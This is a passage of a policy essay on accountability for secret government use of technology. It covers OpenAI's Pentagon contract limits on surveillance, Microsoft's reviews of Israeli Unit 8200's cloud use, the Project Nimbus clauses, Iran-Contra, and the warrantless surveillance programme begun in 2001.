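| General use | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | No |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | No; if no rule requires human control, the clause does not either |
| Weapons testing | Systems must pass the tests in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as dated 25 January 2023 | Perhaps, if the Pentagon later relaxes the directive |
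| High-stakes decisions | The system will not make those that existing rules reserve for a person | No |
| Private information | Intelligence work must follow the Constitution and named laws, with no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans | Hardly; "unconstrained" has no definition |
| Domestic policing | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military involvement in law enforcement, and other laws permit | No |
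| Surveillance of Americans (added 2 March) | No deliberate tracking or monitoring, even with personal data bought from companies | Yes |
| The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | They would need a new agreement | Yes, but OpenAI reports this as an assurance and quotes no clause |

The March wording on bought data matters because American agencies have claimed a right to use such data. In 2018 the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant before obtaining a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency still bought databases of smartphone locations without a warrant. Understanding AI quotes the agency's internal view that the ruling did not apply to commercially available data. A clause that only required lawful conduct would have let the agency run those databases through OpenAI's model.

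The new clause still has gaps. It applies "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. Suppose an analyst uses the model to search a purchased database for a foreign agent, and it has to examine the movements of two million Americans to find him. The Pentagon could say that it was monitoring the agent and that any surveillance of the Americans was incidental.

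Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, criticises the original wording of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says the contract fixes surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so a later change could not loosen the limits. *All Lawful Use* argues that only some clauses mention a date, and that a court would probably read "all lawful purposes" as referring to the law in force at the time of use. It also disputes OpenAI's claim that a model in the cloud cannot power an autonomous weapon, because such a model could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. Understanding AI considers this a small risk for now, because frontier models are too large and poorly suited to fast targeting.

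The best protection in OpenAI's agreement may be the safety stack, if the company can use it to block lawful requests that cross its limits. But Hegseth had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits beyond the law, and the guest authors could not see how the Pentagon would let OpenAI impose such limits by technical means. OpenAI has not published the clause that gives it this control.

### Who decides what is lawful

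A "lawful use" clause depends on how someone interprets the law, and in intelligence work that interpretation can be secret. In 2013 a leak revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under a law that let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Officials had persuaded a secret court that everyone's phone records were relevant. A member of Congress complained that this made a mockery of the legal standard. According to Understanding AI, officials kept the program secret because they believed a public debate would warn terrorists, and they had court approval and kept congressional leaders informed.

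A company that had signed a "lawful use" contract in 2012 would have had no grounds to object if its model was used to sort those records. It probably would not have known about the court's ruling, much as outsiders did not know about the secret legal opinions after 2001. OpenAI's contract lists several laws that were already in force when the phone programme ran.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach. Understanding AI points out that officials could divide a surveillance project among many copies of a model, so that no copy received enough information to reveal the whole project. An engineer with a security clearance who discovered the project would face secrecy rules like those that apply to Anthropic's engineers at the NSA.

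On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". FedScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement mentions no exceptions like Anthropic's. It is unclear whether OpenAI's new agreement keeps its March clauses. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily replace a company that objects to a particular use.

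### A contract found in spending records

Procurement data sometimes reveals access that neither side has announced. *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, by the journalist Jack Poulson, describes a $3.5 million contract found in such data. Hardly anyone had noticed it except a procurement analysis firm that mentioned it on LinkedIn. Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command and the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board.

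The contract was active on 2 March, when OpenAI announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services. The two facts do not conflict, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. But Cyber Command is closely tied to the NSA, so the contract may have been relevant to readers of the announcement.

The records give the customer, the price and a short description, "AI platform training". The description could mean lessons for staff or something closer to operations, and an outsider cannot tell from it which model the command used, on which network or under what restrictions.

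The same records help correct headline figures. By Poulson's account, the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's agreement of up to $200 million. But many military AI deals are Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules and do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. This helps explain why Harris and Cho found only one small Anthropic contract there. In February 2026, the database that did list such agreements began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account.

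Some entries are also false. A security researcher inserted two fake one-dollar subcontracts for OpenAI to show how easy it was, and they were still there when Poulson wrote his article. It is the only detailed account of the Cyber Command contract, and OpenAI did not answer his questions.

### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires all national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff without delay. The agencies had until early October to revise their purchasing rules so that staff would no longer lag behind the public.

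The memorandum is also meant to prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Claude Gov, as Lin described it, already met that standard once installed. It is less clear that OpenAI's service does, because its classifiers can block requests and OpenAI says it can update them. The government may have approved this arrangement, but the published clauses do not show whether it did.

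Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's analysis, takes this to cover companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is narrower, since it concerns a company's ability to interfere and does not mention contractual usage limits. An official could probably still use the provision to punish a company for insisting on such limits. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report these to the President's science and national security advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

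On surveillance, the memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" activities, so it has the same weakness as a "lawful use" clause. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum does make commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting Americans' privacy. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system's operation and results.

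The agencies would do this monitoring themselves. The memorandum does not require them to log prompts, and it gives neither inspectors general nor Congress a right to read any logs the agencies keep. It leaves the detailed reporting rules to a policy due within 90 days, and sensitive matters to a classified annex.

It also told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to start exchanging models and data across their separate secure networks. If a model supplied to one command entered such an exchange, OpenAI's assurance about the NSA would depend on someone checking who had used the model.

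## Microsoft's services and Israel's Unit 8200

A supplier has a better chance of noticing misuse when the customer works on the supplier's own servers. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit and rough equivalent of the NSA, used Microsoft's. From 2022 it reportedly stored recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and Microsoft says it was unaware of this. The case mainly concerns storage and ordinary commercial AI services such as translation, and frontier models play a small and poorly documented part. But Microsoft twice tried to find out what a secret state customer was doing, and it published some of what it learned.

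### What the journalists found

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press article, cites internal company data showing that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. The nearly 200-fold rise is less informative than it sounds, because the article gives no starting figure and use before the war may have been tiny.

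An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. He could then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the army's own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. The military replied that its analysts examine targets independently and that AI makes intelligence more accurate.

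Israel's military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, while OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military. Both can be true, because when another company resells a model, the developer may never deal with the final customer. Enforcement of the developer's usage policy then depends on the reseller. The company data did not show which OpenAI models the military used.

In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a much more specific account, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. This let the unit store the calls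 of millions of people, whereas before it had room only for those of tens of thousands it classed as suspects. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

Documents show that by July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200. The accounts of how the army used the archive come from unnamed people. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza. One officer said colleagues searched it for an excuse to arrest someone when they lacked a good reason, while several sources said it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

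Microsoft told the magazine that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army denied ever working with Microsoft on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services.

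Other parts of the Israeli government knew about the plan, and their recorded concern was lawsuits abroad. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. +972 Magazine's account mentions no parliamentary committee or regulator, in Israel or Europe, that knew of the project.

### Two reviews, four months apart

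Microsoft began its first review after press reports and staff complaints. In its statement of 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

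The statement also disclosed that in the weeks after the October 2023 attack, Microsoft had given Israel "special access" beyond its commercial contracts to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. The public learned of this 19 months later and still does not know what the company provided. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft neither named the outside firm that helped with the review nor released its report. The company also would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

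The second review began nine days after the Guardian's article. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the first results on 25 September in a message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Press reports and staff complaints | The Guardian's article of 6 August 2025 |
| Reviewers | Microsoft and an unnamed outside firm | Microsoft and the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants |
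| Evidence described | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Finding | No evidence of harm or of a breach of terms | Evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's report, including storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services |
| Consequence | None announced | Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for one unit |

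Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft has never said that its routine monitoring flagged a problem.

The data was on Microsoft's own servers, so the limits that the company admitted in May do not explain what its first review missed. Microsoft later confirmed parts of the story from its own business records, without opening any of the ministry's files, and it presumably held many of those records in May. A reviewer can use a bill for thousands of terabytes of storage in the Netherlands to help test a report that a particular unit keeps phone calls there, even though the bill does not show what the files contain. Microsoft described the August allegations as "additional and precise".

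Microsoft staff contributed to the exposure outside official channels. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, observes that journalism prompted Microsoft to act when protests by its employees had not. But the journalists relied partly on Microsoft sources and leaked company documents. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reports that a dozen employees who protested openly had lost their jobs or been arrested.

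Some press accounts of the second review overstate what Microsoft conceded. The New Arab wrote that the company had determined that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith confirmed only parts of the Guardian's report, and those he named did not include the airstrikes or the number of calls. Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026 and left the findings unchanged. It wrote that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but did not report what the ministry answered.

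The digital rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft in May to publish the investigation's findings, and the company released a summary of a few pages. In December 2025, shareholders had voted down a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

### Whose privacy the promise protects

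Microsoft has good reasons not to read its customers' files. A hospital or a newspaper could hardly use a cloud whose owner opened its records whenever someone made an accusation. But in this case the promise not to look protected an intelligence unit, while the people on the recordings had no contract with Microsoft and no way to find out that it held their calls. Smith's message traced both the ban on mass surveillance and the refusal to look at customers' content to the same commitment to privacy, but the refusal kept Microsoft from checking directly whether customers obeyed the ban.

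Microsoft could still have checked indirectly. A cloud company can see how much data a customer stores, in which country, and how heavily it uses services such as transcription, because it bills for them. If a signals intelligence unit suddenly needs space for millions of hours of audio, the company has reason to ask why, even if it never listens to the recordings. Microsoft had far more information about how its services were used than a developer has when its model runs on a classified Pentagon network.

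In the June 2026 summary, Microsoft promises stricter checks before national security contracts, a review of how it handles security clearances outside the United States, and periodic reviews of its policies. Employees will get more guidance and can already report concerns anonymously through a new channel. These steps may lead Microsoft to ask better questions, but none provides for continuous technical monitoring or gives an outside inspector any right of access. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) argues that Microsoft had long had ample reason to look harder at its business with Israeli authorities.

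### Employees with two sets of obligations

Engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 worked together daily, and some of the Microsoft engineers had served in the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the project was. But they knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio, and the source thought the rest was obvious.

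IHRB argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". The commentary states this as fact, although it earlier describes concealment by Israeli staff only as a possibility that executives had to face. Microsoft has published no finding on whether staff concealed information. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) summarises reports by the Israeli business newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, several managers from its governance division reportedly left too, and Microsoft France took temporary charge.

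Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* adds that documents cited in earlier reporting suggested Haimovich had helped expand the relationship with the unit after the 2021 meeting. Microsoft's final summary mentions none of the departures.

The Guardian reported that the investigation also considered whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. Some may also have faced a legal conflict, because an engineer with an Israeli security clearance could break the law by telling Microsoft's lawyers in the United States what the unit was storing, but could break company policy by not telling them. Microsoft's decision to review its handling of clearances suggests that it saw such a conflict, though it has not said that anyone withheld information because of it. Anthropic's engineers at the NSA could face the same conflict.

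### The Project Nimbus contracts

Israel had already tried to prevent a cut-off like Microsoft's. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its security services and military units. In October 2025 the three outlets that had exposed the phone-call archive reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reprints +972 Magazine's version of the story.

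According to the documents, Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service. If they did, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. A Finance Ministry analysis concluded that Israel could use any service it liked, as long as it did not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

The other unusual clause concerns secret court orders. When a court makes a cloud company hand over a customer's data, it often forbids the company to tell the customer. The contract reportedly requires Google and Amazon to warn Israel anyway, by paying it a coded sum within 24 hours of handing over the data. The sum follows the telephone dialling code of the country concerned:

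- An American order (code 1) leads to a payment of 1,000 shekels.
- An Italian order (code 39) leads to a payment of 3,900 shekels.
- If the company decides that it may not reveal even the country, it pays 100,000 shekels, about $30,000.

The warning would come too late to stop the handover, but Israel would learn from it that a foreign investigation existed. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law. Lawyers, including several former American prosecutors, called the arrangement highly unusual, and some experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law.

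Google said it was false to imply that it had taken part in anything illegal, and declined to discuss which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no processes for getting round its duty to keep such orders confidential. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law baseless, and refused to disclose the terms. None of the three directly said whether the clause exists. A finalised contract is stronger evidence than an unnamed source, but it does not show that either company made a coded payment, and neither company answered when reporters asked about this.

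### Whether the customer can simply move

Sceptics of supplier limits can point out that, although Microsoft cut off a service, there is no public evidence that Unit 8200 lost any recordings. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move its archive to Amazon, and after the August article the data appeared to have left the Netherlands. In 2026 Globes reported that defence units had shifted large parts of their computing to Amazon and Google. The ministry reportedly wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale, mostly for simpler products such as desktop software.

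However, Israel's own negotiators were concerned enough about withdrawal of service to ban it in the Nimbus contract two years before the war. Google and Amazon reportedly won the business over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept such terms. Moving an archive of that size also takes time and money, and the unit lost an environment that engineers had built around its needs. The cut-off also benefited the public, because in explaining it Microsoft had to confirm part of a story that the army had denied.

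The larger problem is that the customer can move to a supplier with less control over how its service is used. Microsoft stored the data in Europe, where regulators and courts might have reached it, and could stop the service. Under the Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators, and reportedly gave up the right to suspend service. If the archive did move to Amazon under those terms, Microsoft's attempt to enforce its rules left the project under less outside control than before.

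A frontier model months ahead of its rivals would be harder to replace than storage, which several large companies sell in much the same form. Until a competitor caught up, the model's developer could therefore put more pressure on a customer by threatening to withdraw access, unless the customer already held the weights.

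## Iran-Contra: a secret policy paid for outside the budget

In 1984 Congress cut off money for a war in Nicaragua, so President Reagan's staff sought it from foreign governments, rich Americans and eventually arms buyers in Iran. Unit 8200 reportedly also had another supplier in mind when Microsoft ended part of its service.

### What the Boland Amendments forbade

In December 1981 Reagan authorised the CIA to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Congress restricted this support through a series of spending laws named after Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. A 1987 White House legal memorandum, in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction*, gives their texts.

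The first Boland Amendment, of December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from using that year's defence money to arm, train or advise rebels "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or provoking a war between Nicaragua and Honduras. The administration continued to aid the Contras on the grounds that its own purpose was to stop weapons from reaching guerrillas in El Salvador, although the Contras themselves wanted to overthrow the government. The House had chosen Boland's text over one congressman's broader proposal to ban help for any military activity in or against Nicaragua.

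In December 1983 Congress limited the aid to $24 million. The following spring, the press reported that the CIA had been involved in mining Nicaragua's harbours without properly informing Congress. The second Boland Amendment, which Reagan signed in October 1984, was much broader. It barred the CIA, the Pentagon and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" from spending available funds in any way that had the effect of supporting military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. The CIA told its field officers to "cease and desist".

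The amendment did not name the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), who advise the President and coordinate the departments. In September 1985 the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House body, advised that the amendment did not apply to them, partly because they coordinated operations rather than running them. Justice Department lawyers concluded that it did apply, because an executive order made the council the highest body responsible for foreign intelligence. The board was wrong about the staff's role, since an NSC aide, the Marine officer Oliver North, was by then running the Contras' supply operation. The Pentagon paid North's salary, so the amendment might have covered him even if it did not cover his colleagues.

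### Where the money came from and went

Between June 1984 and early 1986, the President, his national security adviser and the NSC staff secretly raised $34 million from other countries, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987). Saudi Arabia gave $32 million and Taiwan $2 million. At first the Saudi money went straight into bank accounts that the Contras controlled.

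In July 1985 North began sending donations to a private organisation known as the Enterprise. Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, ran it with the businessman Albert Hakim. A Swiss firm kept the books and set up offshore companies in layers. A donor paid a "collecting" company, usually Lake Resources, which passed the money to a "treasury" company for one region of the world. That company then paid an "operating" company that bought weapons or flew aircraft. If a company attracted attention, Hakim could drop it and use another.

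North and two professional fundraisers also raised $10 million from private Americans, but only about $2.7 million of it reached the Enterprise or the Contras. Most of the rest went to the fundraisers' salaries and expenses. More than $1 million paid for publicity, including television advertisements in the districts of congressmen who might change their votes on Contra aid.

The Enterprise's largest source of income was Iran. In the summer of 1985, Israel proposed selling American missiles to Iran, despite a United States embargo, in return for the release of seven American hostages held in Lebanon. The Enterprise joined the scheme that November and became the middleman in 1986. It bought missiles from the CIA at cost and sold them for much more. In February 1986 it received $10 million for 1,000 anti-tank missiles, paid the CIA $3.7 million for them, and spent about $800,000 on transport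 and other costs, leaving a profit of roughly $5.5 million.

Four such transactions produced a surplus of $16.1 million, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988, abridged edition). Only about $3.8 million of this reached the Contras. The committees worked out that figure by subtraction. The Enterprise spent $7.2 million on the Contras. It had about $1 million before the first Iranian deal and later received $2.4 million in donations for the Contras, so the remaining $3.8 million must have come from Iran.

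| Money into the Enterprise | $ million | Money out | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sales to Iran, including Israeli payments | 31.3 | Contras and Central America | 16.5 |
| Contras' payments for weapons | 11.3 | Buying and shipping the missiles | 15.2 |
| Donations for the Contras | 3.9 | Other projects, including weapons sold to the CIA | 3.1 |
| Sales to the CIA, and interest | 1.5 | Other spending | 1.0 |
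| Total | 48.0 | Total | 35.8 |

The Enterprise therefore took in $12.2 million more than it spent. Secord, Hakim and an associate took $4.4 million of this in commissions on weapons they supplied to the Contras and the CIA, an average mark-up of 38%, although Secord had claimed it was 20%. Secord and Hakim took another $2.2 million for private ventures and personal use, and $5.6 million was still in Swiss-managed accounts when the operation ended. The Contras had bought their weapons largely with Saudi gifts, so part of the Saudi money became private profit. North and his superior, John Poindexter, testified that they did not know how much of the Iranian surplus had stayed with the Enterprise.

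North testified that William Casey, the director of the CIA, wanted the Enterprise to become a permanent, self-financing organisation that could run covert operations around the world without money from Congress. It had already bought a ship and supplied radios to a foreign political party. But Casey died before he could respond to North's testimony, and nearly all the evidence about his role comes from North, who had an interest in sharing the blame.

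### How officials kept it deniable

Using the NSC staff avoided the agency that Congress was watching. When the New York Times reported on North's work in August 1985, Lee Hamilton, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, questioned the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, who said North was not involved with the Contras' funds and gave them no military advice. Hamilton accepted his word and dropped the inquiry.

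Reagan approved the first missile sales without signing anything. Israel sent 504 missiles in August and September 1985, and McFarlane later said the President had agreed. Reagan first confirmed this, then said he could not remember. The Attorney General, Edwin Meese, argued that the President's agreement counted as an oral finding, although Reagan's own rules required findings in writing.

In November the CIA helped Israel ship 18 anti-aircraft missiles. In early December Reagan signed a finding meant to authorise the shipment retroactively, which described a simple exchange of weapons for hostages. Poindexter, who became national security adviser that month, destroyed the finding a year later. He testified that he did so because its disclosure would have been politically embarrassing.

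On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, authorising direct American sales to Iran. The law then required him to notify Congress of covert actions in a "timely fashion" and let him limit prior notice to eight of its leaders. On Poindexter's recommendation he told none of them. He later claimed he had never read the finding, according to the reference article *Iran-Contra Affair*.

No finding authorised the use of Iranian money for the Contras. Poindexter testified that he approved this "diversion" himself and did not tell the President, so that the President could deny knowing about it. Officials also kept the Saudi gifts secret from Secretary of State George Shultz because he had objected to asking other countries for money.

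The congressional committees concluded that officials had hidden North's Contra operation to keep Congress from learning that they were evading the Boland Amendment. Poindexter and North said they feared leaks, but North also testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about the operation.

### How it came out

The exposure began abroad on 5 October 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the Contras. The surviving crew member, Eugene Hasenfus, said he worked for the CIA. Four weeks later, the Lebanese magazine Ash Shiraa reported the missile sales, as the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022) recounts. Reagan initially denied that the government had any connection to the plane and said the reports of trading weapons for hostages had "no foundation".

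North shredded documents, and his secretary, Fawn Hall, altered others. She later smuggled papers out of the office in her boots and under her clothes. But on 22 November a Justice Department official found a memorandum describing the diversion, and Meese announced the discovery three days later. Meese had questioned Poindexter, Casey and other senior officials alone and without taking notes, so investigators lacked another possible record.

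### What the investigations could prove

Reagan appointed the Tower Commission, which reported in February 1987. It could not compel anyone to testify. Reagan told it that he had not known the NSC staff was directly helping the Contras. Three months later, he said publicly that supporting them had been his own idea.

The congressional committees had subpoena power and a staff of almost 100. They used the Enterprise's ledgers to trace the money, although about $900,000 in cash payments remained unexplained. They could not establish whether Reagan knew about the diversion, because officials had destroyed records and Casey was dead. They still held Reagan responsible, because he had approved the missile sales and encouraged his staff to keep the Contras going.

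Independent counsel Lawrence Walsh investigated possible crimes for almost seven years. His *Executive Summary* states that he found no credible evidence that Reagan had broken a criminal law, and could not prove that Reagan knew of the diversion. But Walsh concluded that senior officials had developed both policies and then deceived Congress about how much they knew. His best evidence came from private notes, including those of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, which investigators obtained only in the early 1990s, too late for most prosecutions.

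Eleven people were convicted in an investigation that cost $40 million, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Most had lied to Congress, withheld information from it or committed financial offences. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts. Congress had made the two men testify on television under immunity, so prosecutors could not use their testimony against them. The judges found that this testimony might have influenced trial witnesses.

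The charge that best described the affair never reached a jury. Walsh had accused North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim of conspiring to defraud the United States, partly by supporting a war in defiance of Congress. The judge ruled that such a conspiracy could be a crime, but had to dismiss the charge against North when the administration refused to declassify information North needed for his defence. In December 1992, less than two weeks before Weinberger was due to stand trial for perjury and false statements, President George H. W. Bush pardoned him and several others, including three CIA officials.

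### Who controls foreign policy, and who controls the money

Eight of the committees' 11 Republicans, led by Congressman Dick Cheney, signed a minority report. In a passage published by the National Security Archive, they called the affair "mistakes in judgment" and denied that there was a constitutional crisis. They argued that the Constitution gives the President his own powers over foreign relations, which Congress cannot take away by attaching conditions to a budget. On this view, Congress could refuse to fund the Contras but could not stop the President from asking other governments to help them.

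Defenders of the administration cited a 1936 opinion in which the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the government in international relations. They also blamed Congress for changing its mind, with some justification, because Congress changed the rules on Contra aid five times between December 1983 and October 1986, when it restored full military support.

The majority agreed that a President could urge other countries to give money to the Contras. But they argued that once officials controlled the money, it became government money, and the Constitution let them spend it only if Congress appropriated it. Otherwise, they argued, a President whose budget Congress had rejected could use gifts to raise an army. The law already required officials to deposit any money given to the government in the Treasury.

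The majority argued that it made no difference that the Enterprise was nominally private. They cited a court ruling under which the relevant factors are who set up an organisation, what it is for, where its money comes from and who decides how to spend it. North had asked for Lake Resources to be created, arranged nearly all its income and directed its spending on aircraft, weapons and a ship. The majority added that the missile profits belonged to the government in any case, because the missiles had been government property.

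The majority had the better argument about the Enterprise, but its argument is less conclusive for the early Saudi payments, which went directly to the Contras. Those payments may have been constitutional, but a State Department official had assured Congress that nobody was asking for such gifts, and conceded that the Boland Amendment prohibited asking for them. His colleagues had not told him about the Saudi money. While the ban was in force, the administration assured Congress that it was obeying the law and never claimed, as the minority later did, that the law was unconstitutional.

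### What Congress changed in 1991

The committees recommended detailed changes to the law on covert action, and Congress adopted many of them in 1991.

| What happened in 1985 and 1986 | What the committees recommended | What the 1991 reform did |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan approved the first missile sales orally | A signed finding, within 48 hours in an emergency | Required written findings, with the same 48-hour limit |
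| He signed a finding after the November shipment | A finding before the action starts | Barred findings from authorising past actions, except in an emergency |
| NSC staff ran operations without a finding | A finding for any government body, whatever the source of funds | Extended the requirement to every department, agency and entity |
| Foreign states and a private company took part in secret | Each finding to disclose outside participants, and Congress to learn their identities | Required the finding to say whether outsiders would pay or take a significant part |
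| Officials used findings to get round other laws | A statement that no finding can override a statute | Adopted the rule |
| Congress heard nothing about the January finding for ten months | Notice within 48 hours of approval, without exception | Kept the "timely fashion" rule, with no deadline |

The largest gap is in the last row. A President must now give reasons for the delay, but he can wait to give them until he reports the operation, which may be over by then.

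The committees also wanted the definition of covert action to include asking a foreign country or private citizen to carry one out. Bush refused to sign a 1990 bill partly because it covered such requests, and Congress left the clause out of the 1991 law. A President might therefore ask an ally to act and argue that the operation was the ally's. Congress also did not adopt the proposal that every finding expire after a year unless the President renewed it. The 1991 law also created the exception for traditional military activities.

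None of this would necessarily have exposed McFarlane's false answers to Hamilton. To make such lies easier to detect, the committees recommended an audit staff for the intelligence committees and an independent inspector general for the CIA. Congress created the post in 1989, but the inspector general has no authority to inspect the NSC staff.

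## Warrantless surveillance and Total Information Awareness after 2001

Reagan's staff hid the missile sales to Iran from Congress altogether. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration told a few legislators about a secret programme of warrantless surveillance, but they could do little with the information. In 2003 Congress publicly stopped funding another project, Total Information Awareness, but parts of it reportedly continued elsewhere under new names.

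### The President's order

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get approval from a special court, which sits in secret, before intercepting communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. On 4 October 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to do this without the court's approval. The fullest account of what became the President's Surveillance Program is a report by the Inspectors General of the Department of Defense, the Department of Justice, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009). At first the public got only a short summary. The New York Times sued for the rest and obtained a partly declassified version in April 2015. The Justice Department's inspector general announced a further release in January 2016 (DOJ OIG, 2016).

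David Addington, counsel to Vice President Dick Cheney, drafted the order. Cheney had led the Republican minority in the Iran-Contra investigation. The order covered the content of calls and emails when there was probable cause to believe that one party was involved in international terrorism. It also covered metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, which the NSA collected in bulk. An analyst would start with a suspect's telephone number, list every number it had called or received calls from, and then do the same for each of those numbers. In 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see about one in four million of the telephone records it held.

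The order's wording even let the NSA intercept calls between two people inside the United States. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, said he realised this only when Addington raised it in a discussion about renewing the order, and that he told Addington the NSA would not intercept such calls.

Each authorisation lasted 30 to 60 days, and Bush signed 43 of them by December 2006. Each renewal rested on a memorandum about the terrorist threat, which the CIA wrote at first. The memorandum ended with a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, recommending that the surveillance go ahead. If a draft did not make a compelling case, the CIA's acting general counsel asked for more information about threats. Frequent renewal should in theory have forced the government to ask whether the programme was still worthwhile, but the memoranda did not routinely assess whether it had helped against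 earlier threats.

Congress might have changed the law if Bush had asked. In the days after the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the President order such surveillance without a court's approval. The NSA's general counsel wrote to ask the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no record of a reply.

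### What the companies knew

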